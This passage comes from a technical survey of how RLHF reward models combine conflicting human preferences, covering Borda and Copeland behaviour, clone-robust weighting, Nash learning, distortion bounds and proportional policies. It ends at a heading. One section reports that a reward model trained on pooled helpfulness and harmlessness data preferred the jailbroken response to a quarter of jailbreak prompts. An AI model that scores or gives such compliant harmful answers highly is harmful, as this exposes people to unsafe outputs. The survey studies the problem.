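The choice of raters also affected the models' scores. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. The emotional awareness scores are based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, so a higher score does not show that a group's judgment was better. The training algorithm made a larger difference. When the researchers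 trained models on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, reduced it by 0.020.

### When both answers are acceptable

Some split votes involve no disagreement. Suppose 100 people find two replies equally acceptable and pick one at random because the form requires a choice. The vote will be close to 50–50. It will also be 50–50 if half the people accept only the first reply and half accept only the second. A developer can tell these cases apart by asking which replies are acceptable, since each reply gets 100% approval in the first case and 50% in the second.

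Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, make this argument with data from Malaysia. One of their examples is the year the country became independent. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so each date is right in one sense. The researchers took recurring topics from Malaysian online discussions and used a language model to generate prompts about contested local issues, such as religion and the use of Malay at work. They collected three AI responses to each prompt, and three participants judged whether each response was acceptable. After filtering, the data covered 20 participants and 107 prompts.

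For 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. Picking a single winner discards the other acceptable responses, and Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create the consensus that training a reward model then appears to uncover.

The 79% figure reflects how readily participants accepted responses and provides no evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints behind them. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if every judgment were an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-approved responses. The main point has better support from the simpler finding that one person accepted more than one response to the same prompt in 225 of 321 cases (70%).

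Acceptable does not mean equally good, however. Someone can accept both dates and still prefer an answer that explains the difference.

### Error to remove or plurality to keep?

For decades, researchers in language processing treated disagreement between annotators as a defect. That made sense for tasks such as labeling parts of speech, where experts assumed each word had one correct label. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) describes how this view changed as researchers took up subjects such as hate speech and began to use disagreement as information that could improve their models. Xu and colleagues want to go further and preserve disagreement as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German).

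This claim differs from the one Ali and colleagues make. A developer who keeps disagreement only because it lowers toxicity can drop it when a test shows no benefit. That test would not be a reason to drop it if disagreement is worth keeping because people's different values deserve a place in systems that affect them. Xu and colleagues accept that some situations require a single decision, and they point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but record the dissenting opinions.

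They do not want to preserve mistakes, so they separate legitimate variation from annotation error, which comes from carelessness, misunderstood instructions or a faulty interface. They acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice, and this is the weakest point in their position. To show that error is the smaller part, they cite Zhang and colleagues for the claim that it accounts for fewer than a quarter of disagreements. But the category behind that figure counts flawed responses and does not measure annotator carelessness.

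Some disagreements are clearly about facts, and others are clearly about taste. One HelpSteer2 prompt asked for an efficient algorithm to find a generator, a number whose powers produce every member of a certain mathematical group. One response named Pollard's rho, a method for factoring numbers, and the other named the sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists primes. Annotators split over which was better, although neither method can find a generator by itself. No similar fact can settle a split over whether a poem about refried beans sounds enough like "Jabberwocky". Most pairs are harder to classify, because one reader may find a longer reply more complete, another may find it padded, and a third may not have read all of it.

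### One split vote, three treatments

A developer who knows why each annotator voted as they did must still decide what the votes are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can represent the public, with the authority to make decisions that bind the developer.

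MultiPref includes a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response helps and the other refuses. Suppose that seven of ten annotators prefer the helpful response:

| Role of the annotators | What the 7–3 vote means | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Some annotators have misunderstood the policy | Applies the designers' own answer, even if only three people chose it |
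| Evidence about a fact, such as whether the ideas could help someone do harm | The majority is more likely to be right | Records one answer, giving more weight to relevant expertise |
| Evidence about a community's views | Roughly 70% of the community favors helping | Records 70%, and keeps the dissenters |
| Authority | Representatives have voted | Follows the result under a rule that is fair to the minority |

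The same vote can support very different conclusions about a fact and about public opinion. Suppose each annotator is right about a factual question 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. A 7–3 vote then makes the majority's answer about 97% likely to be correct, so it is reasonable to treat the question as settled. If the vote is used to estimate public opinion, the estimate is that 70% of people agree with the majority, with a margin of error of about 28 points because only ten people voted.

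The interpretation of agreement statistics also depends on the annotators' role. A low kappa suggests a problem if they are meant to apply the designers' policy or identify a fact. But if they are meant to represent a population, it may accurately reflect disagreement within that population, and removing dissenters to raise it would make the sample less representative.

Coyne classifies the work of Ouyang and colleagues as extension, because they wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened applicants for agreement with them. In its early work on helpful and harmless assistants, Anthropic mostly treated annotators as evidence. It let them interpret those two words as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Authority has the strictest requirements, since the annotators must be a random or representative group and the developer must consent to be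 bound by them. A developer who selects contractors for agreement and presents the result as the public's choice claims a legitimacy that the process did not provide.

Confusion about these roles may cause disagreement. OpenAI asked its contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't make clear by whose standard. One contractor could apply company policy to the video game request, another their own conscience, and a third their guess at the average user's standard. Coyne suggests that this partly explains the low agreement between annotators in the field, though nobody has yet tested how much it would help to clarify the instructions.

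Coyne mainly recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities and choosing a role for each. Developers could decide matters of style themselves, ask competent people about medication doses, survey a community about offensive language, and let a representative body decide on political controversies. Coyne therefore disagrees with Xu and colleagues about response length, the most common source of annotators' disagreement in both datasets. Coyne regards style as largely for the developer to decide, while Xu and colleagues count differences over conciseness and tone among the human values that a dataset should preserve.

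Having annotators judge each quality separately would at least keep disagreements about length from being mistaken for disagreements about facts. Someone must still decide how to weigh accuracy against style when one response is more accurate and the other has better style. Coyne notes that the designers, the evidence or a representative body could settle that question too.

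## What rule combines conflicting judgments into one score?

A reward model gives each response a single score, however many people judged it and however much they disagreed. Fitting the model combines their judgments as an election combines votes, and researchers in social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, have identified the voting rule it follows.

Suppose that five annotators compare three replies to the career prompt: A, the list of concrete steps; B, the general encouragement; and C, a third reply. Three annotators rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. A beats each of the other replies by three votes to two, but the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first:

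| Reply | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | −1.24 |

A reply's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The fitted rewards rank replies by Borda score rather than by pairwise majority. They imply that 58% of people prefer B to A, although 60% of these annotators prefer A. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ then raises the policy's odds of giving B instead of A 21-fold.

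### Why the fit follows Borda scores

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this always happens under ideal conditions. Annotators must compare every pair equally often, the data must be unlimited, and the reward model must be free to give each response any score. The proof takes only a few lines. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $z$. The fit minimizes

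$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero, which gives

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$ times the number of alternatives. Adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$ to both sides, as if each response were also compared with itself, turns the left-hand side into $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ and the sum is over all responses. Because $f$ is the same for every response and increases with $t$, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

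In the example, the fitted rewards imply that A beats B 42% of the time and beats C 78% of the time. Both figures are wrong, but their average is the correct 60%. The fit reproduces each reply's average win rate, but not its win rate against each opponent.

Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and pointed out that it doesn't depend on having different annotators. The fit averages in the same way over anything that affects the choices but is missing from the data, such as the instructions an annotator was following.

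The link to Borda also means that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who like A best falsely rank C above B, B's score falls to 0.5 and A wins with 0.6. A user who wants to promote a cause might do this, but a contractor paid per comparison has little reason to.

### Majority labels change the rule

Developers who collect several judgments of each pair often keep only the majority's choice and treat the rest as noise. In the example, this turns A's 60% against B into 100%. The theorem still applies, but to the new shares, so A scores 1, B scores 0.5 and C scores 0. The fit now follows the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win, and the winner changes to A.

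The Copeland rule counts a majority of 51% as much as one of 99%, and it often produces ties. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, all three replies tie.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes reward modeling in general as similar to picking Copeland winners. That description fits reward models trained on majority labels, but not those trained on the full set of votes. Most public datasets have only one judgment per pair, which leaves no majority to take. A reward model trained on them has to estimate vote shares from similar pairs, so the Borda theorem probably describes the result better.

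### Compromise or blandness?

One argument for Borda is that it takes into account how far apart the annotators rank A and B. The three who prefer A rank B directly below it, while the two who prefer B rank A last, with another reply in between. B is therefore ahead by a total of four places in the minority's rankings and behind by three in the majority's, which gives it the higher Borda score. If a wider gap in rank indicates a stronger preference, B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

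Maskin (2025) defends this way of counting in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*. The economist Kenneth Arrow required that a society's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks those two. Maskin argues that this is too strict because it makes the result insensitive to how strongly people feel. His weaker condition also lets the result depend on how many options each person ranks between the two. Borda is the only rule that satisfies both this condition and several standard requirements. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and Barokas and Nitzan (2025) extend the result to finite groups in *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies*.

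Siththaranjan and colleagues add a statistical argument for the case where each person's score for a response is the response's average score across people plus a personal deviation. If these deviations are independent and have the same spread for every response, then under mild conditions the fit ranks responses by their average score. Borda is therefore harmless when disagreement is mostly noise of the same size for every response.

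Average scores and Borda scores can rank responses differently when some responses divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated responses numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone gives a response below 0.8 a score equal to its number. Above 0.8, half the people give it twice its number and the other half give it zero. The average score still equals the number, so response 0.9 is better on average than response 0.7. But the Borda score is 0.5 for response 0.9 and 0.8 for response 0.7, because half the people put response 0.9 at the bottom. The learned rewards closely matched the Borda scores, not the averages.

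Critics call the result bland. A joke that half of users love and half dislike loses to one that everybody finds passable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that chatbots may feel like "the safe average" because of this loss function as well as deliberate safety tuning. This is plausible, but safety tuning, written style guides and the KL penalty could all produce the same impression, and the theorem does not show which is responsible.

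Whether blandness is a fault depends on the task. Someone who wants one medical leaflet for a whole city has good reason to avoid a version that half the readers reject. Poems chosen the same way lose much of what readers value. When there are only two replies to rank, Borda is a majority vote, because no other replies can fall between them to indicate how strongly someone prefers one. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a college admissions chatbot has mostly high-income users, who would slightly rather read about something other than a grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out, even though the students who need it lose a great deal.

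### Near-duplicates can change the winner

The case for Borda uses C to measure how strongly annotators prefer A or B, so it matters where C came from. Suppose C is a slightly worse rewording of B. Before C is added to the pool, A beats B by 60% to 40% and leads by 0.41 in fitted reward. After C is added, B leads by 0.31, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B has gained from easily beating its own copy, and the two annotators who seemed to dislike A intensely have only ranked two versions of the same reply above it. Maskin's condition doesn't rule out this reversal, because it applies only to comparisons between elections with the same candidates.

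Such copies are hard to avoid because developers usually sample the responses from a language model, which tends to repeat a few basic answers with different wording, order or length. The number of versions of each answer that annotators see depends on the sampling, so the reward partly depends on it too.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose a repair in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*. They represent each response as a point in space, so that similar responses lie close together. The weight $w(y)$ of a response is the share of the whole space that lies nearer to it than to any other response in the pool. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the weights of both responses:

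$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The last term keeps the scores finite. In one illustration, three responses at three corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, while the third and its copy share the remaining 0.42. A cluster of copies therefore has about as much influence as a single response. If the responses are evenly spread, all the weights are equal and the method reduces to the ordinary fit.

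Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a sufficiently close copy barely changes the weighted fit, provided that people's scores vary smoothly across the space. Annotators must then be almost evenly split between a response and its copy. The career example breaks this condition because all five annotators prefer B to C. If A has a weight of one-half and B and C have one-quarter each, B still wins, with a weighted Borda score of 0.575 to A's 0.55. This score counts a response's contest with itself as a half. A would win under the weighted fit if fewer than 90% of annotators preferred B to C, compared with fewer than 80% under the ordinary fit.

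The method also depends on the chosen measure of similarity. If one reply recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and another recommends 50 in nearly the same words, a poor measure would treat them as copies. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers must now decide when two responses count as close, instead of having to find duplicates. Developers must also decide how large the space of possible responses is, since the weights are shares of that space.

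Procaccia and colleagues tested both fits on the prompt "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the ordinary fit, descriptions of romance had the highest average reward, but descriptions of art overtook them when the researchers added near-copies to the data. The weighted fit gave each topic about the same reward with and without the copies. The test shows that the problem can arise with real text and a neural network. It gives little evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers set up sharply divided topics, and they note that ordinary answers to this prompt might be more balanced.

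### When the score contradicts everyone

Borda scores never contradict a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers $y$ to $z$, then anyone who prefers $z$ to a third response also prefers $y$ to it. So $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every other response, and it beats $z$ directly. But the theorem assumes that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters, which lets it score responses that nobody has judged but also means that changing one score changes others.

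Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that a reward model with shared parameters can reverse a unanimous preference. They study linear rewards, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features. In their example, two groups rank six responses and agree on the order of only one pair. The best-fitting reward ranks that pair in the opposite order. The result holds for the logistic loss and a broad family of other convex losses.

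Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure with a simpler case in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. It has one annotator and a limit on the overall size of the weights. Here is a version with numbers filled in, for an annotator who gives warmth a weight of 1 and detail a weight of 0.5:

| Reply | Detail | Warmth | Annotator's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
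| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator prefers F to E, but the fitted reward ranks E above F. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the loss is lowest with a weight of 0.998 on detail and 0.055 on warmth. Two of the three comparisons involve D, which has far more detail than the others, so weight on detail produces confident predictions for both. E and F are so alike that even the annotator's own weights, scaled to the same limit, would predict only a 51% preference for F. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a budget, which is allocated where it lowers the loss most.

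Developers often impose such a limit by penalizing large parameters, as Christiano and colleagues did. Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect even without a penalty. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction adds a heavy loss from the judgments that favored the other option, so fitting the model keeps the weights small.

A more flexible model does not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy construct failures for polynomials of any fixed degree and for simple neural networks of any fixed width, with bounds on the networks' parameters. Their constructions use more responses as the model grows. Four are enough for a linear reward, while the proof uses 8 for a quadratic one and 27 for a network with two hidden units. A model of any size will therefore fail on some dataset, but a large model may still be able to fit the dataset that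 a developer actually has.

The practical danger is smaller than the theorems might suggest. In all these constructions, the two responses in the reversed pair have nearly identical features, so their rewards differ very little. The linear setting also holds the features fixed, whereas developers usually train them along with the rest of the reward model. Large groups of annotators are also seldom unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reversal would then give a less helpful and more toxic response the higher score.

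Majority labels do not solve this problem either. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the majority results must sometimes violate unanimity. Their alternative fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that a linear reward could rank there without reversing a unanimous pair, and picks the one with the most majority wins. This works only if some linear reward respects all the unanimous pairs, which they guarantee by assuming that a linear reward could produce each annotator's ranking.

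Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity when the comparisons are spread equally over all directions in feature space and the two responses always differ by the same amount. Real comparisons don't meet these conditions, but a developer could get closer to them by giving more weight to rare kinds of comparison. Even when they hold, the fitted ranking can contradict the majority.

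### Have these failures appeared in real reward models?

There are few direct measurements. The clearest count comes from Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), who report it in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. They used data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator for group discussions, in which five people had each ranked four AI-written statements on a question. In each trial they drew 500 questions, used an existing language model to turn each statement into 768 features, and fitted a linear reward:

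| Pairs that the fitted reward reversed | Bradley–Terry fit | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majority pairs | 22.71% | 1.72% |

The method adds a correction to each statement's linear score. The corrected scores must order every pair of statements as the unanimous or majority judgment does, except for some majority pairs dropped to break cycles. The method keeps the corrections small and penalizes the linear part for the comparisons it gets wrong. The researchers then drop the corrections, which would not exist for a new statement, and count the pairs that the linear scores still reverse.

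The same features could therefore represent almost all of the majority preferences, so the loss function probably accounts for most of the 22.71%. Reversing a majority is not always an error, since Borda does so by design. The 2.24% is harder to defend. But the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, and 768 weights can fit a few thousand pairs closely without generalizing, so the results do not show that their method would rank new statements better.

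Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models built from full language models. They trained the models on a public Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. One model learned from each half, and a third learned from both without labels showing which standard applied. The researchers then gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a chatbot to break its safety rules. One response in each pair was safe and the other complied.

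| Training data | Prefers the jailbroken response | Matches annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model preferred the harmful response to a quarter of the jailbreaks, although half of its training data came from people who were judging harmlessness. Pooling helpfulness and harmlessness into one score caused a problem here, but the experiment does not establish that the Borda rule in particular was responsible. Many other ways of averaging the two would also give a harmful answer a high score if it was helpful enough.

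The Habermas rankings would allow a sharper test. A researcher could train an ordinary reward model, features included, on the rankings for some of the questions and test it on the rest. Where the Borda winner and the majority winner differ on a test question, the candidate the reward model scores highest would show which rule it had learned.

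## What are the alternatives to a single pooled score?

Suppose three people rank three replies to the career prompt. Ana ranks A over B over C, Ben ranks B over C over A, and Chloe ranks C over A over B. The group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle.

No single score can represent a cycle, because matching all three majorities would require $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the three replies equal scores, because their Borda scores are equal, and so it predicts an even split in every comparison. Training on equal scores doesn't change how often the model gives each reply, so a model that gives reply A 90% of the time before training will still do so afterwards.

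Some proposed alternatives still train one policy for everyone but choose it directly from the comparisons or vote shares. Others keep several scores, one for each group or even each person.

### Choosing by lottery

When no reply beats all the others, a policy can choose at random among them. Let the margin $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be $y$'s lead over $z$. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the replies so that its average margin against every alternative is zero or more. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn, who developed it for elections.

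In the example, every margin in the cycle is one-third. If the lottery gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, its average margins are

$$\text{against A: } \frac{c-b}{3}, \qquad \text{against B: } \frac{a-c}{3}, \qquad \text{against C: } \frac{b-a}{3}$$

These add up to zero, so if none is negative, all three must be zero. That gives $a = b = c = 1/3$.

When the margins are unequal, each reply's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If A beat B by 80% to 20%, and the other two contests in the cycle were 60% to 40%, the lottery would choose C 60% of the time and A and B 20% each. C gains from A's large win over B because C beats A.

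A maximal lottery gives a probability of 1 to a reply that beats every other by a majority. In the earlier example, three of the five annotators ranked A first and two ranked B first, so the lottery always picks A, although the Bradley–Terry fit favors B. It would also pick A without C, the slightly worse rewording of B, in the pool. Adding exact copies of a reply never disturbs a maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however close they are.

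### Training by self-play

A language model has too many possible responses to list in a table of margins. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) therefore treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and a preference model trained on human comparisons estimates the chance that people would prefer one to the other. The method looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

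$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium strategy, so no opponent can beat it more than half the time. With a fixed list of responses and no KL penalty, it is the maximal lottery.

Since both players have the same options, one model can play both sides. The simplest approach would be to switch repeatedly to whatever beats the current policy, but this never settles when preferences form a cycle. If C beats A, B beats C and A beats B, the policy moves from A to C to B and back to A. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies Nash learning to image generators, avoids such jumps by penalizing moves far from the previous policy.

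Training in small steps shifts probability toward responses that currently win. Suppose the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Against a response drawn from this policy, C wins 57% of the time, A wins 50% and B wins 43%. The next update therefore makes C more likely and B less likely. Updates like this can still circle the equilibrium, so *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* uses a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy as the opponent. It proves that, with a fixed list of responses, the policy then converges to the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game.

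*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a simpler form of self-play, in which both responses come from the current policy. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) computes an equilibrium among $N$ responses sampled when a prompt arrives. It compares responses in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of $N$. Comparing every pair of 64 responses takes 2,016 comparisons, while a reward model can score them in 64 steps. The preference model makes these comparisons instead of people, but any mistakes it learned from their data carry over to the policy.

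### How much satisfaction can a method lose?

Cycles are one reason to use Nash learning. Another is how well it serves people on average when their preferences differ. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction a method delivers, so a method with a distortion of 2 can deliver as little as half of what was possible.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person's satisfaction $u$ with a response lies between 0 and 1. A person prefers $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\eta\,[u(y) - u(z)])$. The number $\eta$, called the inverse temperature, measures how reliably choices follow satisfaction. (Gölz and colleagues write it as $\beta$, which here is the strength of the KL penalty.) If people pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, $\eta$ is $\ln 99$, or about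 4.6. For large $\eta$, the results are:

| Method | Distortion without a KL penalty | Distortion with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About $\eta/2$ | About $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $\eta$, and at most of order $\eta^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Any method with one comparison per person | At least about $\eta/2$ | At least about $\eta/2$ |

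The exact bound for Nash learning is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

At $\eta = 4.6$ this is 2.34, so Nash learning delivers at least 43% of the best achievable average. The proof is short. Write $U$ for average satisfaction and let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2})/\eta$. The shape of the logistic function ensures that

$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac{1}{2} \;\le\; \eta\,\big[\tfrac{1}{4}\,U(y) - \ell\, U(z)\big]$$

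No policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time, so the Nash policy wins at least half its contests against the policy with the highest average satisfaction. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero, so that policy's average satisfaction is at most $1/(4\ell)$ times the Nash policy's, which is the bound above.

No method can do better in the worst case if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose that 2.3% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. With $\eta = 4.6$, every comparison splits evenly, so no method can identify the special response from the data. Yet its average value is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for the others, a ratio of 2.34.

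RLHF can do worse because it fits one score to whichever comparisons are most common. Take three responses and the same $\eta$:

| | Value to 95% of people | Value to 5% of people | Average | Chance of beating C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.8% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 5.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | – |

If C appears in the data 50 times as often as A or B, almost every comparison of A or B is against C, and the fitted reward ranks B above A. This does no harm when the policy is free to choose C. But if the reference policy almost never produces C, a strict KL limit prevents the trained policy from choosing it, and RLHF chooses B over A, although A is worth nearly four times as much on average and people prefer it to B 68% of the time. Nash learning would use the comparison between A and B directly.

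Gölz and colleagues prove that limiting the KL divergence and penalizing it lead to equivalent policies, so the example also applies to ordinary RLHF.

These bounds describe what a method can guarantee, but they are a poor guide to typical performance. In the example with the special response, the worst-case ratio corresponds to a loss of only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. The severe result for RLHF depends on a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the reference policy gives. Developers often sample the compared responses from a model similar to the reference policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave RLHF's exact distortion in that case as an open problem.

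The guarantee for Nash learning also has conditions. It applies to one prompt at a time, requires plenty of data, and assumes that everyone's satisfaction is on the same scale. It weakens as annotators become more consistent, because perfectly consistent choices don't show how strongly people feel.

### A guarantee for every group

An average can be high even when one group fares badly. If half of users value only reply A and half value only reply B, a policy that treats all users the same can reach an average satisfaction of at most 0.5 out of 1. A policy that takes each user's group as an input can give everyone their favorite.

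*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extended the Nash learning bound to every group on a list the developer draws up in advance. The problem is hard because the groups can overlap, and ten groups can form more than a thousand combinations, too many to train separately. The algorithm keeps one lottery for each group and mixes the lotteries of all the groups a user belongs to. Each comparison then updates all of that user's groups.

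The amount of data this requires grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favorite response, and the policy can produce it within the KL limit, the group's ratio approaches 1, which is better than the general bound.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each training participant's ratings into a single simulated choice, then used the ratings of people left out of training to measure satisfaction. Among six overlapping groups, the worst-served group had an average ratio of 1.08, where lower is better. Serving the coffees at random gave that measure a value of 1.12, while Nash learning, which optimizes for the whole population, did worse than random at 1.28.

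When the researchers added noise to the simulated choices, with $\eta = 4$, the worst-served group's ratio under Nash learning was 1.27, well below the theoretical bound of 2.07 for the whole population. However, choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among the texts a chatbot can write. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings. A developer who uses the method must know each user's groups during training and when the model answers.

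### Giving each view its share

If 51% of people prefer A and 49% prefer B, Nash learning gives A every time, and so does RLHF when the KL penalty is negligible. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a policy that gives each response about as often as people rank it first.

Pairwise vote shares do not fully determine those first choices. Suppose that half of a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A. Every comparison splits evenly, and B is nobody's favorite. If half instead rank B over A over C and the other half C over A over B, every comparison still splits evenly, but B is the favorite of half the people.

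Vote shares do set an upper limit. If only 40% of people prefer B to A, at most 40% can rank B first. Kim and colleagues therefore take each response's lowest vote share against any alternative and make its probability proportional to that number:

$$\pi(y) \propto \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

For the five annotators in the earlier example, the lowest shares are 60% for A, 40% for B and 0% for C. The policy gives A 60% of the time and B 40%, which matches the first choices. In the populations where every comparison splits evenly, it gives each reply a third of the time, even where nobody ranks B first.

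The researchers tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Against a film chosen at random, the proportional policy won 60% of comparisons, RLHF 78% and Nash learning 77%. In return, the proportional policy recommended every film with a probability of at least 49% of its share of first choices, on average across repeated trials. RLHF and Nash learning never recommended some films that had fans. The similar win rates of RLHF and Nash learning suggest that replacing the Borda rule does not always matter much.

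Kim and colleagues also used their method to train a language model with 3 billion parameters, and compared it with one trained with DPO. On made-up questions about favorite colors, their model's win rate against the original model was 62%, compared with 86% for DPO. On a public set of instructions, with GPT-4.1 simulating people who wanted different styles, their model's win rate was 84%, compared with 85% for DPO. The lowest ratio of a style's probability to its share of first choices was 0.50, compared with 0.38 for DPO. For people with different levels of expertise, that ratio was nearly the same for both models. Their method takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

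Proportional policies also limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. But they give each user a random draw from the population's favorites, which may not be their own. With a 60–40 split, a proportional policy gives people their favorite 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), while always choosing the majority's favorite does so 60% of the time. Proportionality therefore makes more sense as a way to vary a model's output across many conversations than as a way to please a particular user.

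### Keeping more than one score

A reward model can also learn a range of scores for each response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this under the name distributional preference learning. In one version, the model predicts a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the chance of preferring one to another is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

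where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a divisive joke has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, while a plain answer has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The joke wins on average, but a cautious developer could rank responses by their 10th percentile, which is −2.8 for the joke and 0.5 for the plain answer.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models that predict a spread identified contested pairs better than Bradley–Terry models did, but still not very reliably. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that no estimator in a broad standard class can, in general, use anonymous comparisons to recover how much people's scores differ. The predicted spread therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

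Another option is a small set of reward models, each with a weight, whose combined choices match the observed vote shares. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a way to preserve disagreement without first sorting annotators into groups. Three equally weighted models, one for each person's ranking, reproduce the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe exactly. A developer can then show users several answers, draw one at random, or let each user pick a model. The drawbacks are that the developer must train and run several models, and that different sets of models can fit the same vote shares. With the evenly split populations, for example, one set would include a model that ranks B first and another would not.

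### Protecting the worst-off group

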